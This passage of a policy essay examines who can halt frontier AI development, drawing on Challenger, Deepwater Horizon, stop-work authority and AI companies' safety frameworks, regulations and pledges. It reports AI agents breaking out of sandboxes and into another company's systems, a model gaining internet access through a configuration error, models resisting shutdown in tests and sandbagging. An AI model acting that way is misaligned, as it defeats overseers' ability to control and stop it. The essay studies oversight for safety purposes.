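| The evidence is inconclusive | Continues | Stops |
| The board is split | Continues | Stops |
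| The decision owner is away | Continues | Stops |
| The work is safe, but the team cannot show it | Continues | Stops, and the project loses time for nothing |

Under the first rule, a dangerous run stops only if someone sees the evidence, recognises what it means, is willing to act, and reaches a person who can halt it. If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, the run would stop only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Under the second rule, the same run goes ahead only if the team persuades a supermajority of the board that it is safe. This protection depends on how well the board questions the team, and a board that approves every case is in effect applying the first rule.

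The space shuttle Challenger launch in January 1986 shows how a default can change during a single meeting. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints, and they wanted no launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers, and returned to recommend launching. The air temperature the next morning was 36°F (2°C). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

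Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who first backed the engineers and then changed his mind, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove it was not. The engineers could not do that because they had little data from cold launches.

NASA's procedure required Thiokol to recommend the Challenger launch in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. A vice-president in Utah signed instead and faxed the page to Florida. An AGI project that relies on signed approval should name the signatory in advance and let that person's refusal stand, even if a colleague is willing to sign.

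Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the poll that mission controllers take before a launch, in which the controller at each station answers "go" or "no-go" and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Thiokol's engineers had no place in that poll, and the officials who gave the final approval for Challenger did not know of their objection. Any list of people who can each stop a model's release will have the same weakness if it leaves out the people who understand the part most likely to fail.

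### What a pause costs

Work can't wait for a board vote every hour, so between checkpoints it has to continue until someone stops it. How readily staff should do that depends on the cost of a pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause costs $2 million an hour and would avert a loss of $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that a pause of *T* hours averts the loss, the pause pays for itself when

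*p* × $10 billion > *T* × $2 million.

A one-hour stop therefore breaks even at a probability of 0.02%, and a 24-hour stop at 0.48%. Dividing the loss by the cost of the pause gives the number of false alarms whose combined cost would equal one averted loss.

| Length of pause | Cost | Break-even probability | False alarms that one averted loss would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2 million | 0.02% | 5,000 |
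| 24 hours | $48 million | 0.48% | About 208 |
| 1 week | $336 million | 3.36% | About 30 |
| 30 days | $1.44 billion | 14.4% | About 7 |

Imagine that an engineer finds an odd pattern in the logs and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it signals a disaster a stop would avert. That is enough to justify an hour's pause but not a day's. If her colleagues then find a harmless explanation, the run resumes and the project has lost $2 million. If they find a second log that raises the estimate to 2%, a pause of up to 100 hours would be justified. So a suspicion is enough to start a pause, but extending it should require evidence. The first hour seldom averts anything by itself. It gives people time to investigate, so the $2 million would be wasted if nobody looked at the logs.

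One mistaken one-hour halt is cheap, but two hundred in a year would cost $400 million and lose more than eight days of training. They would be worth it only if the right to halt cut the yearly chance of the $10 billion loss by at least four percentage points. The cost would be higher still because a large run takes time to restart. People who have answered thirty false alarms may also be slow to answer the next one.

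Stopping work can also do harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button can injure the riders, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut such plants down in a set order. Halting AI agents partway through changing a live system could leave it in a worse state than letting them finish, so the contact person needs a shutdown procedure for each kind of work as well as a switch.

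The arithmetic is only a rough guide. Nobody can tell a 0.02% danger from a 0.2% danger by reading a log, so staff need a list of triggers for stopping work. The formula also doesn't help anyone choose when the possible loss is human extinction, because almost any probability then seems to justify a pause of any length.

### Why workers leave the cord alone

Toyota's andon cord is the usual model for a bottom-up halt. Anyone on the production line who suspects a fault may pull it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for doing so. Pulling the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them have not fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation. The worker gets help within seconds and most pulls cause little disruption, so the cord is easier to use than a switch that idles a data centre. Rosenbacke and colleagues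 also warn that such examples illustrate a principle and are not evidence that it will transfer to AI.

Construction, manufacturing and oil companies have a similar policy called stop-work authority, but workers often don't use it. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports a survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. About 97% said their company let them stop unsafe work, but they had stepped in for only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

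When asked why they stayed silent, about 25% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said speaking up would make no difference. Their pessimism had some basis. Respondents reported that 27% of interventions met with defensiveness and 16% with anger. In about one case in five the other person carried on, and in more than half the person later went back to the unsafe behaviour. The survey was written by employees of a consultancy that trains people to intervene, and its figures depend on what respondents remembered and chose to admit. Even so, the gap between 97% and 39% is too large for a missing policy to explain.

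Bystanders with no boss to fear can fail in the same way. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and that he died ten days later. According to the safety trade magazine ISHN, one of the survey's authors argues that stop-work authority removes only the fear of formal punishment, leaving production pressure and other influences in place.

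Some workplaces make stopping work ordinary. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months at a water company, where a researcher rode along with six repair crews. On more than half the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it to another crew with better tools or more people. Crews didn't have to convince anyone, and they thought of stopping as getting the job done properly, not as a safety decision. Safety checklists had little influence. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead a crew to stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews ignored requirements they thought were impossible to meet, because the next crew would face the same obstacle.

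This study of pipe repair crews is small, but it suggests how an AI project could make stopping easier. The crews stopped easily because they had somewhere to send the work. An AI project could save the state of a training run at short intervals, keep other approved jobs ready for the idle chips, and have a second team on call to investigate. An engineer who halted a run could then hand the problem to that team, and each hour of the pause would cost less. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) likewise conclude in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that stopping depends on a supportive setting as well as on the worker's willingness.

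Training people to speak up is a weaker remedy than its reputation suggests. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife after a junior officer doubted his captain's decision and did not insist. Airlines later adopted crew resource management, which includes teaching junior crew to challenge their seniors, and Hastings-Woodhouse credits it with revolutionising aviation safety. Havinga and colleagues cite studies in which the training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but report that research has not found the programmes as a whole to improve safety. The training may still help, since crashes are so rare that a real benefit would be hard to detect, but on this evidence a project should not rely on assertive engineers to make up for a bad procedure.

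### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well flowed for 87 days. BP, which was responsible for the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had programmes that let any employee stop dangerous work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) explains why such programmes are a weak defence against a major accident.

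Workers can stop only what they recognise as dangerous. Most of the rig's frontline workers said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but supervisors and rig leaders reported that the crew did not always spot the major ones. "They don't know what they don't know," one person said. An AI engineer may similarly notice a crashed process but miss that a model is underperforming on purpose.

Fear also kept people quiet. About a month before the blowout, the inspection company Lloyd's Register studied safety culture on four Transocean rigs. According to Energy Voice, about 54% of the Deepwater Horizon workers it interviewed feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across the four rigs, and nearly 40% said the company usually investigated problems to find someone to blame. After a 2012 explosion killed several workers on a Gulf platform run by Black Elk Energy, federal investigators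 found that contractors had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. Few people blamed their supervisors in the EHS Today survey, but this fear may not have shown up there because the questions were mainly about correcting a colleague, which costs much less than halting an operation.

Workers with the least job security need the strongest protection. Of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon, 118 worked for contractors. A government AGI project would probably also depend heavily on contractors, who can lose their places on a project without being formally dismissed.

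The rig's equipment also failed. A Coast Guard investigation, reported in *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011), found that poor maintenance, inadequate training and the bypassing of alarms and automatic shutdown systems had prevented the crew from shutting down the well. The blowout preventer, a set of valves that should have closed off the well, failed to seal because the drill pipe had buckled. WorkBoat reported that most of the industry did not know the pipe could buckle that way.

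After the disaster, US regulators gave offshore workers both "the responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects to the responsibility. If every worker has a duty to stop dangerous work, managers can blame whichever worker didn't, and people may avoid looking closely at a hazard so that nobody can say they saw it. British and Norwegian law let workers' safety representatives act without imposing a duty on them, and a Norwegian representative who halts work is not liable for the company's losses.

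An accountability chain can likewise give many people the power to halt a run, but it should assign the duty to halt it to the decision owner, who has the information and the pay that go with that duty. Otherwise the most junior engineer on the night shift could end up answerable for failing to halt the run. She should still have to report what she saw, but she should not lose her job for misjudging whether to stop the run.

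The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also objects to the word "imminent". Dangerous plants rely on several barriers, so losing one does not usually make a disaster imminent, but the board argues that losing a critical barrier should be enough to stop work. For an AI project, that would mean halting the agents when their monitoring fails, without waiting for evidence that they have misbehaved. Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, which refers to extreme and imminent risks, would be stronger with this kind of trigger.

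### Sabotage and rivals

An employee could abuse the right to halt, either because they work for a foreign state or because they think nobody should build AGI and call a halt whenever the project makes progress. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review quickly. Whether that is safe enough depends on how fast a model could get out of control. Some researchers think an AI system might improve itself within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly refuted it. She therefore considers an immediate right to halt the most cautious policy, and relies on the requirement for senior approval after an hour to limit sabotage.

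A one-hour limit on halts does not help much if the same person can call another the next day. At an illustrative $2 million each, daily halts would cost $730 million a year. The project could require a second person to agree to a repeat halt on the same grounds, and could review anyone whose halts repeatedly find no problem. The contact person would have to know who called each halt, but the project could keep the name from the employee's managers.

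Competition is harder to deal with. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every laboratory whether its stop would hold if competitors continued. A company can absorb the loss of an hour or a day, but it could lose its place at the frontier in a pause of several months while its rivals build the same thing. In the illustrative calculation, if half of the losses that a pause averts would happen anyway at a rival, the break-even probabilities double, to 0.04% for an hour and 0.96% for a day.

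How strongly competition counts against stopping depends on the danger. If a company's agents are breaking out of their sandbox, stopping them prevents harm whatever anyone else is doing. Competition matters more when the worry is that an entire generation of models is too capable to release safely. For pauses of that kind, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making the limits binding only after a set number of laboratories have signed up. Even a single government project with no domestic rivals might accept more risk for fear of foreign adversaries, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out.

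### Testing the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The Deepwater Horizon crew could have described their blowout preventer accurately and still been wrong about whether it would close the well.

AI systems might not stop on command. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where people could in principle have stopped a physical or autonomous system but did not, they mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure is probably too high as a general failure rate, because a database of harms leaves out systems that people stopped in time. But unlike escalators and trains, agents run in many places at once, so stopping them in one place may leave them working in others. Some models have also acted to avoid shutdown in controlled tests.

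A credible drill would therefore start with a planted fault and no warning to the staff. Independent observers would measure:

- the share of staff who saw the fault and called a halt;
- the time from the first sign of trouble to the halt order, including at night and with the usual contact person away;
- the time from the order until the last process stopped, according to a system that the agents cannot alter;
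- any copies, credentials or network connections that remained active;
- the damage and cost caused by the stop itself, and the time needed to restart;
- who approved the restart, and on what evidence;
- what happened to the person who called the halt, including at the next pay review.

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin shutdowns. A drill that measured only the seconds between pressing a button and stopping a program would have missed nearly all of that time.

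One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop will work when needed. If a stop fails at random with probability *f*, the chance of *n* successful drills in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A stop that fails about 26% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row one time in twenty. Ruling out failure rates above 5% by the same standard takes about sixty drills without a failure. Full shutdowns of a large training run are too expensive to repeat sixty times. A project could rehearse on small runs every week and on the largest system a few times a year, after each major change to the software or the staff. It should publish the failures, because a record with no failures may only mean that the drills were easy.

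## What AI companies' rules and pledges say about stopping

The staff who would run such a drill work under rules that their own company wrote and can change. In these rules, developers describe in some detail the dangers that should stop work, but they rarely say who has to stop it.

Microsoft pledged in its February 2025 framework to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and to resume only once it can. Meta's framework of the same month required the company to stop developing any model whose risk it rated critical, and not to release one it rated high. Google DeepMind's 2025 rules allow general release of a model that has reached a danger threshold only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case. xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote in August 2025 that it would temporarily shut down a system if letting it run made a catastrophe materially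 and unjustifiably more likely. None of the four companies named an individual who must order a stop or an outsider who could require one.

Some newer rules apply to the model instead. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models from resisting correction or shutdown, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for a machine, but it doesn't settle which person can shut the model down or who is accountable for failing to do so.

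### OpenAI's rule and its first use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets more exact triggers for three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

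Some of OpenAI's Critical thresholds would halt work later than others. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. One of the two tests for Critical self-improvement requires the model to let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 (OpenAI gives four weeks as an example), and to sustain that pace for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would have built about three more generations before the halt applied. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner but leaves more to judgement.

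Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" then accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives responsible for the launch schedule can therefore overrule the safety group, and the framework's main text doesn't identify which of them decides. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported.

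OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

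OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before restarting it. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

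OpenAI halted less than its framework's wording suggests, since some training and testing of Astra continued. It could argue that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, or that it had by then specified stricter controls. Either argument may be sound, but nobody outside the company had to accept it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because models were reaching thresholds that it had mostly drafted in 2023. Rules that old probably did need revision. But a developer isn't bound by a threshold that it can change when a model gets close, and readers can't easily tell whether a change improves the rules or evades them. Requiring someone else's consent to the change, or a delay before it takes effect, would help.

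The August changes included one rule that comes close to a proper halt procedure. OpenAI's monitoring system looks for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If everyone met the targets, a pause would begin about an hour after the first sign, compared with the five and a half hours that responders took on 19 July. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model activity it watches, a substantial commitment for a company to make voluntarily. The rule is weakened by making three teams share the duty, with no single person responsible for the decision.

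In September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI told Parks that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026).

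OpenAI paused more than once in two months, which is evidence against the claim that no company can pause while its rivals continue. However, the training pauses of known length lasted 11 days and two weeks, and all of the stops came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. They are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for many months, or in response to a warning alone.

It had not done so earlier in the year. Two employees emailed top executives months before the break-ins to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to New York Times reporting carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. This warning reached people with the power to act, which the sighting in May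 apparently did not, but the employees said no extra safeguards followed.

The same reporting gives a rare indication of who decides. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed. This information is not in the framework and came out only through leaked emails and anonymous staff.

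### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has the most independent power to halt work at OpenAI. Its powers are unusually well documented because two state governments asked for them. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have opposed the change. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments.

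Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses almost identical wording.

Neither text expressly gives the committee power to stop training or internal deployment, but it may have that power anyway. "Mitigation measures" is a broad term, and the committee's remit covers the safety of model development as well as release. California also required a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. But a company lawyer could argue that a right to approve safety processes does not include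 a right to end a training run, and the run might finish before the dispute was resolved.

Other terms give the committee more information and independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors, and it can remove them.

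That last power is weaker than it looks. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, so directors who wanted to discipline the company's board would mostly have had to discipline themselves. The attorneys general required a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) maintains that the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, but calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, partly because of the power to halt a release.

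The memorandum is a signed agreement, so California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no penalties, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order or use his general powers over charities, which he expressly reserved. An OpenAI engineer who believed that the committee had ignored her warning could complain to the attorney general, but she probably couldn't sue under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the two parties.

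Enforcement also depends on the attorney general finding out about violations. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give him advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't expressly require his consent. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine a change of control or mission, but that clause doesn't cover a decision to release a dangerous model. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

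The committee does well on some of the seven conditions for an enforceable chain. It can stop a release, and its chair has good access to information and some independence from the business. But no listed event requires it to meet or decide, it has no deadline, and neither state set any consequence for its failing to act. OpenAI's two August statements about the pauses did not mention the committee. It may have pressed for the pauses in private, or management may have acted without it. A public record of which body made each decision would show which happened without revealing anything about the models.

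### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Several of the changes that Anthropic (2026) lists affect when the company would stop or who could question a decision to continue.

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy, which implied a pause in training if capabilities outran safeguards |
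| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A complete rewrite around published safety goals and regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |

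Anthropic's first policy required the company to stop training stronger models if its existing models became too capable for its safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalled this commitment when OpenAI slowed work on Astra. By 2025 the duty had become more flexible. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

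The clarification in version 3.1 adds nothing enforceable, because every company is already free to pause its own work, with or without a policy. A freedom to pause also means that the decision owner no longer has to explain why work continued past a limit, only why she paused it. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it launched version 3.0, and said that the rewrite was meant to increase transparency and accountability.

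Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers the company's deployed models and gives its reasons for continuing. It assesses both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's work adds to what other developers are already creating. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the reports let Anthropic signal that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk, even when Anthropic decides to proceed.

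Suppose five developers each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of 2%, which hardly anyone would accept, but each can correctly report that its own share is small and that stopping alone would still leave a risk of 1.6%. This is the problem of many hands across an industry. The case for considering marginal risk is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. As a safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk.

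Anthropic created the Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic. Version 3.2 also gives the Trust regular briefings. The policy requires the Trust's approval in marginal-risk cases, which is the closest it comes to giving a veto to people with no financial stake. The Trust has no published power to halt a training run that management considers acceptable on other grounds.

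The policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which Anthropic gave in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and told the board and the Trust before going ahead. The policy therefore makes clear who decides, which most frameworks don't. But a founder has a stake in the company's success, which limits the officer's independence.

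Anthropic has been fairly open about its lapses. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area it had not designed the tests to provide the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months in the new version of the policy, to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay hardly matters, and better tests may be worth waiting for, but Anthropic found the breach, judged its seriousness and changed the rule itself, with no outside body to question whether six months was too long.

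The threshold for automating AI research raised a different difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. In April it clarified that a later version of the threshold applies when AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not when it doubles researchers' productivity. The difference could be large. If researchers become twice as productive but have no more chips, capabilities may improve much less than twice as fast, which would not meet the threshold.

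### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers responsibilities more systematically than the companies do. It applies to systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for that risk throughout the organisation, to give those people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might use these promises as headings in its own policy.

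The code requires signatories to assign four jobs: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning and managing the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the risk management works. Signatories divide these jobs among the board or a similar independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or external auditors, to suit their structure. A company that does this properly will at least know which executive owns a risk, but it does not have to publish the name. The code does not give the overseer a separate power to halt work.

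The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a rule about stopping. A signatory should develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must take measures that may include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The company makes the initial judgement itself, but it is accountable to the EU's AI Office and must justify its judgement to that office.

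Signing the code is optional, but companies must still fulfil the AI Act duties it helps them meet. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it manages systemic risk, and a regulator has no ready-made division of responsibilities to compare with the company's own.

### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

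- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

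The design resembles the lines of defence in a bank, and it would correct some weaknesses. A board committee that received reports directly from an auditor would not have to rely on executives to pass on bad news. But none of the four layers has an explicit power to stop training or release. The committee's duty to ensure that problems are fixed might imply that power, if the committee reads it that way. The auditor can examine and report, but it is chosen and paid by the company it audits.

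The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The first review could therefore take place before the minimum standards are in force. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

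The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". Under the text, the measures could still be made law later.

An agreement without penalties can still have some effect. The signatories know that the administration can pressure them in other ways. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Public deadlines also make it easy to see which companies have missed one. However, it is easier to verify that a company has an auditor than to judge how good the auditor is. A company could meet every December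 deadline by appointing a small team and signing a contract with a firm that has never examined an AI model.

### Independent ratings

The AI Safety Index of December 2025 offers a rough outside comparison of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked eight experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Microsoft was not graded. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AGI.

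The overall grades are a poor guide to halt authority because they average it with other topics, such as current harms and information sharing. A company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if nobody there can stop a training run. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's pauses. A rating of accountability chains would separately grade whether a company names who decides on a halt, specifies what triggers one, and has tested its ability to stop.

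### When a pledge becomes an obligation

A company's promise to stop becomes an obligation when someone else can enforce it through a court or regulator. In the United States, this can happen in several ways without a new AI law.

| Route | Who can enforce it | What they would have to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | The company broke a term | The other party may not want to sue |
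| Corporate charter | Certain shareholders or, for a charity, an attorney general | Directors acted against the charter | Broad wording leaves directors much discretion |
| Regulator's condition | The regulator | The company broke the condition | The regulator may never learn of the breach |
| Securities disclosure | Investors and the securities regulator | A statement that mattered to investors was false or misleading | It protects investors, not the public |
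| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | A claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | A vague promise is hard to prove false |

OpenAI's restructuring used the first three together. The company's charter contains the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters, a contract gives the committee its approval right, and California's memorandum requires both. On its own, the contract would be the weakest of the three, because the nonprofit and the company began with nearly the same directors and would be unlikely to sue each other. The attorney general's involvement matters because he doesn't share their interests.

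Securities law will apply more strongly as AI companies sell shares to the public. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Such a warning mostly protects the company, because investors can't later complain that they weren't told. But a company that made a factual claim, such as that it halts training whenever a model reaches a certain threshold, could face lawsuits and investigation if its executives knew the claim was false. Its lawyers would therefore have a reason to replace "we halt" with "we may halt", which could leave the public with a weaker promise than before.

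Consumer-protection law also gives developers a reason to word their pledges loosely. A developer that advertises independent safety checks that never took place has made a false claim about its product, but one that said it would "aim" to hold a board meeting by January and didn't has probably not misled anyone.

Legislation can make a company's own framework binding, so it matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI has two main documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its official framework under California's frontier AI law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its rule about halting development, remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A commitment that appears only in the older document may bind OpenAI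 no more than its management chooses. The first thing to check about any developer's promise to stop is therefore whether it appears in the text the company has filed with a regulator.

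## Independent boards and supervisors with the power to stop

A company can file its promise to stop with a regulator and still be the only one that decides when it must stop. Two proposals would give that decision to people outside the project's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board for a single government project, while Rosenbacke and colleagues want competing companies to accept a supervisor by contract.

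### A board for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with two main powers. It would approve or refuse the training of any large model that crosses a new threshold of computing power, and particular research uses of a model inside the project. Members could also impose reporting requirements on technical teams, and would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. Congress would grant these powers by statute, because the executive branch runs the project and could withdraw any powers it had granted if the board became inconvenient.

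She wants civilians to lead the board, because AGI's benefits and dangers would extend well beyond the military. She also wants technical experts to be full members. The Manhattan Project shows what can happen when they are not. Its Interim Committee, set up in 1945 to advise the President on nuclear energy, took advice from a panel of four physicists who were not full members. Officials had created the panel partly to appease scientists worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Many scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's view on bombing Japan but could do little except write reports and petitions.

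Two later nuclear bodies had more power.

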